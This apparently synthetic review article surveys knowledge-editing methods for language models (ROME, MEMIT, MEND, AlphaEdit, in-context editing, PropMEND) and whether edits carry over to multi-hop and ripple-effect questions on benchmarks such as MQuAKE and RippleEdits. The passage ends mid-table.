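# Do knowledge edits carry over to related facts? Multi-hop and ripple-effect tests of model editing

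## What an edit is and what should change with it

Model editing is a family of techniques for changing individual facts in a trained language model without retraining it. A language model is a neural network that continues text, and it stores much factual information in its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers learned during training. This information can become outdated. A model that finished training in early 2021 will keep completing "The Prime Minister of the United Kingdom is" with "Boris Johnson" after he has left office, and retraining a large model to correct one name is far too expensive. In *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models*, Zhu, Rawat and colleagues (2020) framed the task as replacing a chosen subset of a model's memorised facts while preserving its performance on all the others.

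Facts about the world depend on one another, but that framing treats them as independent, like rows in a table. Someone who learns that Rishi Sunak has replaced Boris Johnson as prime minister also stops thinking of Johnson as prime minister, and has a new answer to any question about the prime minister's spouse. Whether an edited model does anything similar has to be tested, and hardly anyone tested it in the first years of the field.

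### Facts, edits and chains

Researchers write a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, such as (United Kingdom, head of government, Boris Johnson). To check whether a model has the fact, they turn the subject and relation into a prompt and see whether the model supplies the object. An edit, written (s, r, o → o*), keeps the subject and relation and replaces the object: (United Kingdom, head of government, Boris Johnson → Rishi Sunak). The example comes from Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQUAKE*. (It skips Liz Truss, who held the office for seven weeks between the two men.)

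Some edits add an object without replacing one. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, distinguish modifying a fact the model already has from injecting one it lacks. A new head of government replaces the old one, because a country has only one at a time, but adding a sibling should leave a person's other siblings unchanged.

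Facts form a chain when the object of each is the subject of the next ($o_i = s_{i+1}$). A multi-hop question names the first subject and asks for the last object. "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" is a two-hop question. Before the edit, its chain runs from the United Kingdom to Boris Johnson to Carrie Johnson. After the edit, it runs from the United Kingdom to Rishi Sunak to Akshata Murty.

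The edit supplies only the first link of the new chain, so the model must already have the second. The question never mentions Sunak, the bridge entity between the two facts. If the answer is wrong, the model may have failed to use the edit, or it may never have had the fact about whom Sunak married. A fair test has to rule out the second possibility.

### The ripple effect

A multi-hop question tests one consequence of an edit, while Cohen and colleagues define the set of all of them. Let $\mathcal{K}$ be the set of triples that represents the model's knowledge and $\delta$ an edit. The ripple effect $\mathcal{R}(\delta)$ is the set of triples that the model must add, change or delete for $\mathcal{K}$ to match the world after the edit. For the Sunak edit, that means adding a triple in which Sunak holds the office, deleting the one in which Johnson currently holds it, and changing the one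 that gives the prime minister's spouse. Johnson's marriage is outside the set and should not change.

An edit's severity is the number of triples in the set, $|\mathcal{R}(\delta)|$. Moving Rome from Italy to France is a severe edit because it also changes the country of the Colosseum and many other facts about the city. Giving the musician Prince a new sibling changes only a handful of facts about his family. Edits to famous subjects tend to be more severe.

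The definition does not always settle which facts should change. Cohen and colleagues count the language spoken in Rome among them, but most people in South Tyrol still speak German a century after the province passed to Italy. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) raise a similar difficulty in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* by asking where the prime minister would live if not at 10 Downing Street. Several answers are possible, and the edit does not determine which is right. The new answer to the spouse question, by contrast, follows strictly from the edit and one stored fact, so failures on questions of that kind are much easier to interpret.

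### How the editors work

Most editors make weight edits, which change the model's parameters. The models are transformers, which turn each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward step, which works on each token separately. Several editors are based on the view that the feed-forward step acts as a lookup table, in which the key is a vector that encodes the subject and the value is an output vector that carries what the model has stored about that subject.

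Fine-tuning is further training on new examples. Zhu and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the changed facts alone taught the model those facts well but left it with almost zero accuracy on the unchanged ones. Their remedy, constrained fine-tuning, minimises the training loss on the changed facts subject to $\|\theta - \theta_0\| \le \epsilon$, where $\theta_0$ stands for the original parameters and $\theta$ for the new ones. If $\epsilon$ is too small, the model does not learn the new facts, and if it is too large, the model again loses accuracy on the unchanged ones.

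**MEND**, introduced in *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021), trains small auxiliary networks to transform the gradient, the direction in which ordinary fine-tuning would push the weights. The networks learn to produce a more local update that corrects the answer to a question and its rewordings while changing unrelated answers as little as possible. This keeps computation manageable because the gradient of one layer on one token is the outer product of two vectors, so the networks can process those vectors instead of the full matrix.

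In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first looked for where a model recalls a fact. They corrupted the subject's name with noise, then restored internal states one at a time to see which brought back the right answer. Feed-forward steps in the middle layers, at the last token of the name, played a decisive part. Their editing method, ROME, changes the weights of one such layer. It takes the subject's vector as a key $k_*$ and searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model produce the new object. It then adds a rank-one matrix (the outer product of two vectors) to the layer's weights so that $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$, while disturbing other keys as little as possible.

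**MEMIT.** *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea to thousands of facts at once. MEMIT spreads the change over several feed-forward layers, six of them in the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J. In each layer, it solves a least-squares problem that balances the new facts against an estimate of what the layer already stores. After 10,000 simultaneous edits, GPT-J gave the new answer 96.7% of the time, compared with 21.0% when ROME made the same edits one after another.

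*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) restricts the update further. It collects the keys of about 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix $K_0$ and projects the update $\Delta$ with a matrix $P$ chosen so that $\Delta P K_0 = 0$. The layer's output for those keys then stays the same: $(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) confirmed the main editing scores but found that performance was stable up to 3,000 successive edits and declined after about 5,000.

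**In-context editing (ICE)** puts the new fact in the prompt before the question and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The model has to combine this fact with the knowledge already stored in its parameters.

*Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) stores edits outside the model. For each question, a small classifier estimates whether any stored edit is relevant. If one is, a second model answers using that edit; otherwise the original model answers.

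Synthetic document finetuning is a later and much heavier kind of weight edit. It trains a model on many generated documents that all assume the new fact.

The objectives of the weight editors above reward the new answer, in some cases across rewordings or varied contexts, and penalise disturbance elsewhere. None of them includes a term for facts that follow from the edit. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that ROME's edits work in only one direction, so "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and the reversed sentence each need an edit. Protecting other facts could even work against propagation. If a model has stored "the prime minister's wife is Carrie Johnson" as a separate association, a method that protects stored associations may preserve it even when an edit changes the prime minister.

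### What the older tests measured

Two datasets dominated early evaluations of editors, and researchers still use both. The older, zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), consists of questions about relations between entities. The version that Zhu and colleagues used includes the fact (Della Pia Glacier, continent, Antarctica). An experimenter might use one question to change the continent to Asia, then ask "What continent is Della Pia Glacier found on?" to see whether the change survives rewording. Experimenters usually also ask about an unrelated fact to check whether the edit damaged the model's other knowledge.

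Meng and colleagues found this last check nearly useless. With every editor they tried, the model scored between 23.2% and 24.9% on the unrelated facts, compared with 24.2% before editing. A randomly chosen fact is seldom related closely enough to the edited one for the edit to affect it.

They built CounterFact, with 21,919 records, to be harder. Its edits are false statements that the model initially rates as unlikely, and its damage check uses neighbouring subjects, for which the old object is true and should remain so. An edit that moves one Paris landmark to Rome should leave the other Paris landmarks in Paris. Their results for GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, show how the editors differ:

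| Editor | New object preferred | Same, after rewording | Neighbours keep the old object |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| MEND | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME looks close to solving the problem on these measures, but they count the new object as "preferred" as long as it is more probable than the old one. A model that gives Sunak a probability of 2% and Johnson 1% passes, even if it would write something else.

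A more serious problem is that such scores can be high even when a model's belief hasn't changed. Suppose an edit makes a model answer "Rishi Sunak" whenever a prompt asks for the British prime minister, in any wording, and changes nothing else. The model would get full marks for recall and for rewording. It would also get full marks for leaving other facts alone, precisely because the edit is cut off from everything else it knows. Hase and colleagues similarly describe editing in practice as changing a model's output for a prompt.

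One measure in CounterFact goes a little further. The edited model writes freely about the subject, and the measure compares its vocabulary with that of texts about things that really have the new property. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL described Curie as the inventor of the first vaccine, so the edit had affected more than the edited sentence. But a score for shared vocabulary cannot be used to distinguish an inference from a shift towards medical words, and it does not check whether any particular consequence of the edit is right or wrong.

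### Two early tests of consequences

Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, were the first to measure the consequences of an edit. They deliberately defined "belief" minimally, as an informational state that should combine with other information and show some logical consistency, and they treated these properties as matters of degree. They thought the word "knowledge" was harder to defend because, on the traditional view, it requires truth and justification.

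Their test used pairs of true-or-false statements. If an edit makes a model label "A viper is a vertebrate" as true, the model should also label "A viper has a brain" as true. Before editing, the models labelled the first statement in each pair false but still judged 58% of the entailed statements correctly. Single edits changed the label of the target statement nearly every time and raised the score on entailed statements to between 72% and 76%, depending on the editor. After ten edits in a row, that score fell to between 49% and 61%, roughly what guessing would give.

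Two further results make it harder to assign blame. Hase and colleagues added a term for entailed facts to the training objective of one of their editors, and it brought no improvement. The unedited models were also poor at logic, and an edit can hardly spread between facts that a model does not connect. When the models rejected an entailed statement, they rejected its premise only 16.5% of the time. These models were small, with around 100 million parameters.

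Onoe, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Can LMs Learn New Entities from Descriptions?*, studied injection by giving models a one-sentence definition of something that had appeared after training, such as a new television serial, and testing inferences from it. For example, a model that learns that something is a TV show should predict that people watch it. On 170 simple multiple-choice items, fine-tuning on the definition raised the accuracy of GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, from 34.1% to 57.7%. Putting the definition in the prompt instead raised it slightly more, to 60.0%.

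A gap between editing the model and putting the definition in the prompt appeared on real sentences from Wikipedia. These were scored by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the missing words better. GPT-Neo started at 38.8. Fine-tuning lowered this to 36.8 and MEND raised it to 48.6, while the definition in the prompt lowered it to 22.5. A random definition of something else raised it to 55.1, so the benefit came from the definition's content rather than from having extra text.

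Fine-tuning and MEND did help this model when the missing words appeared verbatim in the definition, lowering perplexity from 21.1 to 12.1 and 12.6, respectively. This is what we would expect if the updates taught the model to repeat the sentence more than to reason from it. The result does not show what happens with edits like the Sunak one, where the model already has a competing answer and has to combine the new fact with another. The benchmarks MQuAKE and RippleEdits, also from 2023, test thousands of such edits.

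## Testing edited models with questions about related facts

### MQuAKE

Zhong and colleagues built MQuAKE from Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as triples. They selected 37 common relations and the 20% of entities with the most links in Wikipedia articles, then sampled chains of two, three or four facts. To rule out failures caused by missing knowledge, they tested GPT-J on each fact separately and discarded any chain containing a fact it could not recall. They then instructed ChatGPT to write three questions for each remaining chain, naming only the first entity in the chain.

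The larger of MQuAKE's two datasets, MQuAKE-CF, uses counterfactual edits. One of its questions is "In which city is the headquarters of the employer of WALL-E's creator located?" Before editing, the answer is Emeryville, because WALL-E's creator is Andrew Stanton, his employer is Pixar, and Pixar's headquarters is in Emeryville. The edits make James Watt the creator of WALL-E and move the headquarters of the University of Glasgow to Beijing. To give the new answer, Beijing, the model must combine both edits with the fact that Watt's employer was the University of Glasgow, which neither edit supplies. Zhong and colleagues checked that GPT-J could recall unedited facts like this one too.

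MQuAKE-CF contains 9,218 chains, of which the experiments use 3,000. The other dataset, MQuAKE-T, has 1,868 chains, each with one real-world change, such as Sunak replacing Johnson as UK prime minister. Zhong and colleagues found these changes by comparing copies of Wikidata from April 2021 and April 2023. Most of the differences were changes in how the database classifies things, so they kept only six relations whose changes tend to reflect real events.

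The scoring is generous: a model passes if it answers any one of the three wordings correctly. Zhong and colleagues also measured how often the model recalled each edit and how often it recalled every single fact in the new chain. These are the results for GPT-J on MQuAKE-CF, with the edits for one chain applied at a time:

| Editor | Edits recalled | Every fact in the chain recalled | Multi-hop accuracy | With chain of thought |
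|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100.0% | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 46.9% | 26.5% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| MEND | 73.2% | 60.4% | 8.0% | 11.7% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 84.6% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 91.3% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

With direct answers, the model edited by ROME scores 7.4, which is 18% of the unedited model's 40.5. With chain of thought, where the model writes out intermediate facts before answering, it scores 19.9, or 50% of the unedited model's 39.5. For MEMIT, the shares are 17% with direct answers and 30% with chain of thought. Forgetting can't explain much of the loss, since after editing with either method the model can still recall every fact in the great majority of chains.

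Even before editing, however, GPT-J misses about 60% of the questions with three attempts at each, although it can recall every fact in these chains. Many of the edited model's failures may therefore come from GPT-J's general difficulty in combining facts, and even a perfect editing method might not score much above 40%.

Editing also lowers accuracy much more on chains with many edits than on chains with few, which the averages don't show. When a chain contains one edit, ROME with chain of thought scores 23.7%, compared with 29.1% before editing. With four edits, it scores 5.0%, compared with 53.9%. Accuracy also falls as chains get longer. ROME nearly matches the unedited model on two-fact chains (37.3% against 39.5%) but not on three-fact chains (10.0% against 31.1%). Longer chains tend to contain more edits, so it is unclear whether length or the number of edits matters more.

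Zhong and colleagues conclude that the editing methods fail "catastrophically" and hard-code facts into the model instead of integrating them. This seems right for direct answers, but it is too strong for ROME when there is a single edit and the model can write out its reasoning.

The ranking of editors changes on the real events in MQuAKE-T. MEND, ROME and MEMIT all get GPT-J to recall at least 99% of the edits. With chain of thought, MEND then scores 38.2% on the multi-hop questions, ROME 11.3% and MEMIT 4.8%, while the unedited model scores 46.8%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that MEND may be especially good at certain relations, such as head of state, which matters a lot in a dataset with only six relations. When they apply the edits for all 1,868 chains at once, MEND's score falls to 4.6% and MEMIT's to zero.

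### RippleEdits

Multi-hop questions check that an answer changes when it should. Cohen and colleagues designed RippleEdits to test a wider range of consequences, including facts that should stay the same. Their six criteria are easiest to see with an edit that gives Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe:

| Criterion | What should be true after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Carminowe's siblings include Prince |
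| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | The siblings of Prince Roger Nelson include Carminowe |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same as before |

Both compositionality criteria use two-hop questions. The edited fact is the first hop in compositionality I and the second hop in compositionality II.

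Cohen and colleagues generated the questions from Wikidata, using handwritten templates and logical rules for 54 relations. The abstract gives the benchmark's size as 5,000 edits, but the paper's subsets add up to 4,000. Of these, 2,000 are recent facts that older models lack, 1,000 are false statements about randomly chosen subjects, and 1,000 are about subjects with heavily viewed Wikipedia pages and are also false. Each edit comes with about 19 to 27 questions on average.

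Before scoring an editor, the researchers removed failed edits and questions that relied on facts the model didn't have. For example, if an edit gave someone a new mother, they checked that the model could name the new mother's children before asking about the person's new siblings. For GPT-J, this left about a third of the questions about random subjects and three-quarters of those about popular ones. The scores therefore cover only successful edits, whereas MQuAKE's multi-hop scores also include failed ones.

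Even with this filter, the weight editors averaged only 38% to 66%, depending on the model and subset. Subject aliasing, where accuracy never fell below 86.8%, raises these averages somewhat. On GPT-2 XL, averaged over the three subsets, MEND, ROME and MEMIT scored between 13.6% and 39.1% on logical generalization, the two compositionality criteria and relation specificity.

The relation specificity scores, from 34.4% to 39.1%, are especially bad. These questions cover other facts about the edited subject, such as Prince's mother, which the model had answered correctly before the edit and which the edit should not have changed. Older checks for damage used unrelated facts or neighbouring subjects, so they could easily miss these errors.

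ROME on GPT-J scored 53.8% on logical generalization for random subjects but 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest this could be because edits to popular subjects are more severe. That is plausible, but the filter also keeps a much larger share of the questions about popular subjects, so the two scores come from differently selected questions.

They also examined 200 of ROME's failures on each of three models. Across the models, the old answer made up 20.5% to 27% of these failures, replies such as "unknown" or "a mystery" made up 31% to 45%, and wrong or unrelated answers made up 34.5% to 42%. Most failures were therefore changed answers, so an edit can evidently alter what a model says about a related fact without making it correct.

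### Errors in the MQuAKE dataset

*MQUAKE-REMASTERED* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a later audit of MQuAKE led by a different Zhong, reported that up to 33% or 76% of the benchmark's questions and answers were corrupted. These errors arise only when an experimenter applies the edits for many chains at once.

Suppose one chain has an edit that makes the Indian actor Kamal Haasan a US citizen. Another chain, which has no edit of its own, ends in a question about the continent of Haasan's country of citizenship. The listed answer is Asia, so a model that has properly absorbed the edit will answer North America and be marked wrong. Applying the edits for 100 chains contaminates 76% of the chains in MQuAKE-T in this way, and 67% of the 3,000 chains from MQuAKE-CF. The original experiments scored only chains with edits of their own, so this problem did not affect them.

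The 33% figure is the share of chains that conflict with another chain when the edits for all 3,000 are applied together (998 chains). For example, one chain's edit changes the official language of Helsinki to Black Speech, while another chain relies on the language still being Finnish. These conflicts don't occur when the edits are applied for one chain at a time. Zhong and colleagues also removed them from the revised set of 3,000 chains, which was used for the GPT-J results above.

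Defective questions are a more serious problem for those results. In 672 of the original 3,000 chains, all three wordings of the question leave out part of the chain. One chain runs from the theologian Albert Mohler to his employer to the employer's religion, but all three questions ask only about Mohler's own religion. If an edit changes his employer, no model can work out the intended answer from the question. The revised set still has 633 such chains.

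These questions could exaggerate the damage from editing, because a model might give the expected answer by luck before the edit but be unable to give it afterwards. In the worst case, GPT-J would have answered all 633 correctly before editing and none after ROME's edits. Removing them would then still leave a large fall with direct answers, from 24.6% to 9.4%, but no gap with chain of thought. The questions surely distort the results much less than this, but the direct-answer result is clearly more secure.

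Cleaning the data matters most for comparisons between good methods. The auditors propose a method called GWalk, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and stores the edits as a graph. The model first breaks a question into a starting subject and a list of relations. At each step, GWalk searches the graph for a matching subject and then a matching relation. If it finds both, it uses the stored object as the answer. Otherwise, the model answers from its own knowledge. The answer becomes the subject for the next step.

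With the model Vicuna-7B and the edits for 1,000 chains, correcting the dataset raised GWalk's accuracy from 36.07% to 57.37%. The score of MeLLo, an earlier memory-based method, barely moved, from 14.4% to 14.63%. A method that follows the edits faithfully loses marks wherever the answer key ignores them, while a method that is usually wrong has little to lose. (MeLLo did gain on MQuAKE-T, from 30.84% to 44.37%.)

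The weight editors still scored poorly on clean data. The auditors extracted 6,334 chains whose edits never conflict and applied the edits for at least 100 of them at once. ROME scored below 1% on each of three models, and MEND scored about 7% to 13%. ROME's figure includes thousands of chains that had no edits, so the combined edits had probably damaged the model's ability to answer questions at all, which is a different failure from not using a new fact.

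### Do newer editors still fail?

The original experiments used editors from 2022 or earlier. In *ThinkEval*, Baser, Divakaran and Gurusamy (2025) tested AlphaEdit and four other weight editors on models including Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They checked whether the old fact could still be recovered through a series of simple questions, rather than whether the model gave the right new answer.

In their main example, Baser and colleagues use AlphaEdit to change Harry Potter's school from Hogwarts to Ilvermorny in Llama 3 8B. The edited model answers Ilvermorny when asked directly. But they had found 100 chains of up to five questions that led from Harry to Hogwarts, and 80 of them still led there after the edit. One chain asks for Harry's house, which is Gryffindor, and then which school Gryffindor belongs to.

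They measured this across 1,406 chains with a score called indirect fact recovery. For a chain $i$ of $n_i$ questions, let $R_i$ be the product of the probabilities of the original answers before editing and $R'_i$ the same product afterwards. The score is

$$\text{IFR} = \frac{\sum_i \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_i}} \cdot \frac{R'_i}{R_i}}{\sum_i \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_i}}}$$

so shorter chains count for more. A score of 1 means that the old fact is about as easy to recover as before, and 0 means that every chain has broken.

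On Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit succeeded on 95.8% of direct questions but had a recovery score of 0.51. ROME had a better recovery score, 0.13, but Baser and colleagues found that the model retained surrounding facts less well after ROME edits, with a retention score of 0.69 compared with 0.89 for AlphaEdit. ROME may keep the model from recovering Hogwarts largely by damaging what the model knows about the wizarding world. A low recovery score is therefore weak evidence that an edit has propagated.

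Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, using newer editors on 839 edits from the popular subset of RippleEdits. On Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit succeeded on 99.2% of the edits themselves but scored 60.5% on logical generalization. Their own method plans the changes to an edited fact and its neighbours together, and rejects edits that it predicts will go wrong. It scored 72.1% on logical generalization but succeeded on slightly fewer of the edits (96.2%).

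These scores are much higher than the 5.5% for ROME on GPT-J in 2023, but they are not comparable because Huang and colleagues gave every editor a set of related facts to edit along with the main one, so the editors had help propagating the change. Under these conditions, ROME scored 53.8% on Llama 3. Even with this help, AlphaEdit missed about two in five of the logical consequences, which suggests that the problem remains.

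### Consequences that an edit leaves open

The right result of the Harry Potter edit is not obvious. Perhaps Harry was never in Gryffindor, or perhaps Gryffindor is now a house at Ilvermorny. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, by Hase and colleagues, illustrates the same difficulty with 10 Downing Street. In another of its examples, a model learns that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, but they could both be American, both Canadian, or both from a third country. One philosophical approach, which goes back to David Lewis, is to choose the possible world most similar to the actual one, but it is often unclear which world that is. When it is unclear, a benchmark has no correct answer to compare with the model's.

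Other consequences are a matter of degree. If biologists establish that a newly discovered species is a vertebrate, this should affect how likely we think it is to be venomous, but even experts could reasonably disagree about the probability.

MQuAKE largely avoids this objection by adopting the convention that the listed facts change and everything else in Wikidata stays the same. If James Watt, who died in 1819, created WALL-E, we might wonder whether WALL-E is still a film or whether Watt still worked in Glasgow. The convention settles these questions and makes Beijing the only correct answer. A model that gives a different answer has failed to follow the chain, though its conclusion about the imagined world may still be reasonable. The convention is much more natural for real changes like the Sunak edit.

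RippleEdits is more exposed to ambiguity about which facts an edit should change. In the Prince example, Prince's mother should stay the same when Carminowe becomes his sibling. Yet one of the logical rules that Cohen and colleagues describe gives a person the same mother as their sibling, which would make Carminowe's mother Prince's mother too. The edit could equally well change Carminowe's mother, or make the two men half-brothers. Someone has to choose between these outcomes, and the choice affects which answers count as errors.

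Hase and colleagues responded by building an artificial world in which the right answer is always defined, even when it is a probability. They generated a corpus of 204 million tokens about people and other entities taken from Wikidata. Some properties in this world depend on others. For instance, where someone studied affects their likely occupation. They trained a small, 83-million-parameter transformer from scratch on this corpus, and it memorised more than 90% of the 100,000 basic facts.

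They then fitted a Bayesian model to the same corpus to serve as an ideal reasoner. To predict the occupation $d$ of a person $s$, it considers every place $u$ where the person might have studied:

$$p(d \mid s) = \sum_u p(d \mid u)\, p(u \mid s)$$

The experimenters treated an edit as new evidence about $u$, strong enough to make the new place of study very likely. They used the Bayesian model to calculate how the probabilities of different occupations should shift, then compared the edited transformer with those predictions. They edited the transformer by fine-tuning it with rank-one updates to its feed-forward layers, a method that other researchers had found competitive with ROME.

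In one case, the researchers changed where the writer Grace Stone Coates had studied to San Salvador University. In this world, that edit should change her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. The transformer learned the new university but did not update her occupation. Across all the edits that should have altered a dependent answer, accuracy on the edited fact rose from 90% to 100%, while accuracy on the dependent fact fell from 97% to 1%. For the dependent facts, the average gap between the transformer's probabilities and the Bayesian probabilities grew from 0.34 to 0.59. Facts about other people hardly changed.

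The 1% result is striking, but the standard is demanding. In this world, occupation depends only on place of study, so the Bayesian model ignores the corpus's direct statements about Coates's occupation. In real life, someone who had repeatedly read that Coates was a producer would have good reason to keep believing it after learning that she had gone to a different university. The transformer may also have memorised each person's occupation separately without learning how education affects it, in which case it had no learned connection that would carry the edit over to her occupation.

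The transformer was also bad at logic before editing. For example, the probabilities it assigned to a statement and its negation did not add up to one. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model might do better, and they tested only one editing method.

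## Facts in the prompt compared with facts in the weights

When an edited model fails to use a new fact, either the edit was poor or the model can't make the inference. One way to tell is to give the unedited model the new fact in its prompt. If it answers correctly, it can make the inference.

### The "Imagine that" baseline

Cohen and colleagues tried this on RippleEdits by putting one sentence before each question. For the Prince edit, their template gives roughly "Imagine that Nicholas Carminowe would have been the sibling of Prince". They chose the hypothetical wording because many of the edits contradict facts the model has stored.

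On average, this simple method beat ROME by more than 10 points on the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX and by 29 points on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. It also did less damage to LLaMA, which correctly answered 78.0% of the relation specificity questions for popular subjects with the prompt, compared with 20.6% after ROME's edits. But ROME did better on some tests, such as compositionality I for recent facts, where GPT-NeoX scored 54.3% with ROME and 29.0% with the prompt.

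The benchmark scores only successful edits, so its scores don't show how often prompting fails. Cohen and colleagues reported no prompting scores for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J because at most 20% of the edits in each subset were testable. With the weight editors, 40% to 76% of the edits were testable on GPT-J. Prompting was apparently less reliable than weight editing at getting these smaller models to state even the edited fact.

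When prompting failed on the larger models, they mostly abstained with answers such as "unknown". Abstentions made up 65% of 200 failures on GPT-NeoX and 71% on LLaMA, compared with 40% and 45% for ROME. The models gave the old answer in only about a tenth of the prompting failures. GPT-3 abstained on 49% of a sample of logical generalization questions, compared with 28% for LLaMA. Some of these abstentions are reasonable, since a person asked to imagine that Prince had another sibling might well decline to say who that sibling's mother was.

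Because the benchmark filters questions separately for each method, ROME and the prompt did not answer quite the same ones. Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025), in *PropMEND*, removed this problem by giving every method the same questions from RippleEdits. They also separated questions whose answer appears in the edit sentence, which a model can answer by copying, from those that need some other fact. Every compositionality II and subject aliasing question in their test set is of the copying kind. These are their results for Llama 3.2 1B:

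| Method | Answer appears in the edit | Answer does not appear |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 11.6% | 9.2% |
| Fact in the prompt | 36.7% | 22.4% |
| Further training on the edit sentence | 76.0% | 7.8% |
| MEND | 64.5% | 8.2% |
| MEMIT | 22.5% | 12.7% |

Further training and MEND were much better than the prompt at getting the model to repeat the new object, but they did not improve its score on questions that need another fact. The prompt more than doubled that score, to 22.4%. This is still low, partly because many of the questions concern obscure people and places that a small model has learned nothing about.

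### MeLLo

Zhong and colleagues built a more elaborate method, MeLLo, to go with MQuAKE. It stores each edit as a sentence outside the language model, whose weights stay unchanged. A separate retrieval model turns the sentences into vectors so that MeLLo can find the one closest to a given question. A prompt with four worked examples shows the language model how to proceed.

Zhong and colleagues illustrate the method with a question that asks for the capital of the country of citizenship of Ivanka Trump's spouse, after an edit that makes Jared Kushner a Canadian citizen. MeLLo works through the question as follows:

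1. The model writes a subquestion, "Who is Ivanka Trump's spouse?", and gives a tentative answer from its own knowledge, Jared Kushner.
2. MeLLo retrieves the closest stored edit, which is about David Cameron's wife. The model judges that this doesn't contradict its answer and keeps Kushner.
3. The model asks for Kushner's citizenship and tentatively answers the United States. This time the closest edit makes Kushner a citizen of Canada. The model notices the contradiction and switches to Canada.
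4. The model asks for the capital of Canada and answers Ottawa. The closest edit concerns the capital of the United States, so Ottawa becomes the final answer.

The table compares MeLLo with weight editors that used chain of thought. The first column in each pair gives the score after applying the edits for one chain at a time, and the second gives the score after applying the edits for all the chains together.

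| Method | MQuAKE-CF, 1 chain | MQuAKE-CF, 3,000 chains | MQuAKE-T, 1 chain | MQuAKE-T, 1,868 chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT on GPT-J | 11.8% | 5.4% | 4.8% | 0.0% |
| MEND on GPT-J | 11.7% | 6.1% | 38.2% | 4.6% |
| MeLLo on GPT-J | 38.9% | 14.2% | 85.9% | 30.7% |
| MeLLo on GPT-3.5 | 52.1% | 30.9% | 91.1% | 85.5% |

When the edits come from a single chain of facts, MeLLo on GPT-J scores almost as high as unedited GPT-J does on the original questions (39.5%), and about twice as high as ROME, the best weight-editing method in that setting.

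### Is the comparison fair?

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of where the fact is stored, because MeLLo also helps the model reason. On MQuAKE-T, MeLLo scores 85.9% with GPT-J, while unedited GPT-J scored 46.8% on the original questions with chain of thought. Even a perfect edit is unlikely to nearly double a model's ability to combine facts, so much of the gain must come from splitting the question into parts and checking each answer.

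A weight-edited model might also do better if a program led it through the right subquestions. GPT-J could still recall the separate facts in most chains after MEMIT's edits, so with this help it would probably answer many more of the multi-hop questions. The published scores therefore show only that these models fail to use an edit when they have to plan the chain themselves, and the edited fact may still be useful in other kinds of reasoning.

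Prompting also has an advantage when the experimenter supplies exactly the fact that the question needs. A deployed system would have to find that fact among all its edits. MeLLo on GPT-3.5 retrieved every relevant edit for 88.1% of chains when it searched one chain's edits, but for 59.7% when it searched the edits for 3,000 chains, and its accuracy fell too. Putting every edit in the prompt avoids the search, but in an audit of MQuAKE, in-context methods ran out of memory when there were many edits.

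Unnecessary facts in the prompt can also lower accuracy. Liu and colleagues asked a small model simple questions that needed no new information, such as what the currency of the United States is. Adding a new fact about a fictional person or company before the question lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 86.2% on one test set and from 91.1% to 81.5% on another.

None of this accounts for the "Imagine that" result, where the prompt supplied one sentence and no help with the reasoning. But the weight-editing methods in these comparisons had also not been trained to produce the consequences of an edit. Two later methods that were trained to do this come much closer to the results of prompting.

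### Training an editor to propagate facts

PropMEND, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, trains MEND's auxiliary networks on questions that follow from the edited fact instead of on rewordings of it. If $\tilde{W}$ stands for the updated weights and the fact has $P$ such questions $q_i$ with answers $a_i$, the networks minimise

$$L = -\frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P} \log p_{\tilde{W}}(a_i \mid q_i)$$

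together with MEND's penalty for changing unrelated answers. Once trained, the networks need only the sentence that states a new fact. They have to produce an update that spreads to its consequences without seeing any questions about them.

On the RippleEdits questions whose answer does not appear in the edit, PropMEND scored 22.4%, the same as putting the edited fact in the prompt. Liu and colleagues then built a cleaner test from fictional people and companies linked to well-known real entities. In one text, Adam Jacobson was born in the United States, spent most of his adult life in South Korea and retired to China. The model is asked for the currency of the country where he was born. To reduce failures caused by missing knowledge, they chose facts about the real entities that a small model could mostly recall, and gave the model some extra training on them.

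They also varied whether the auxiliary networks had encountered the real entities and the relations in the questions during training. "New" in this table means new to those networks, since the language model itself, Qwen2.5 1.5B, already knew about them:

| Entities and relations | No edit | Fact in the prompt | PropMEND | Larger PropMEND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
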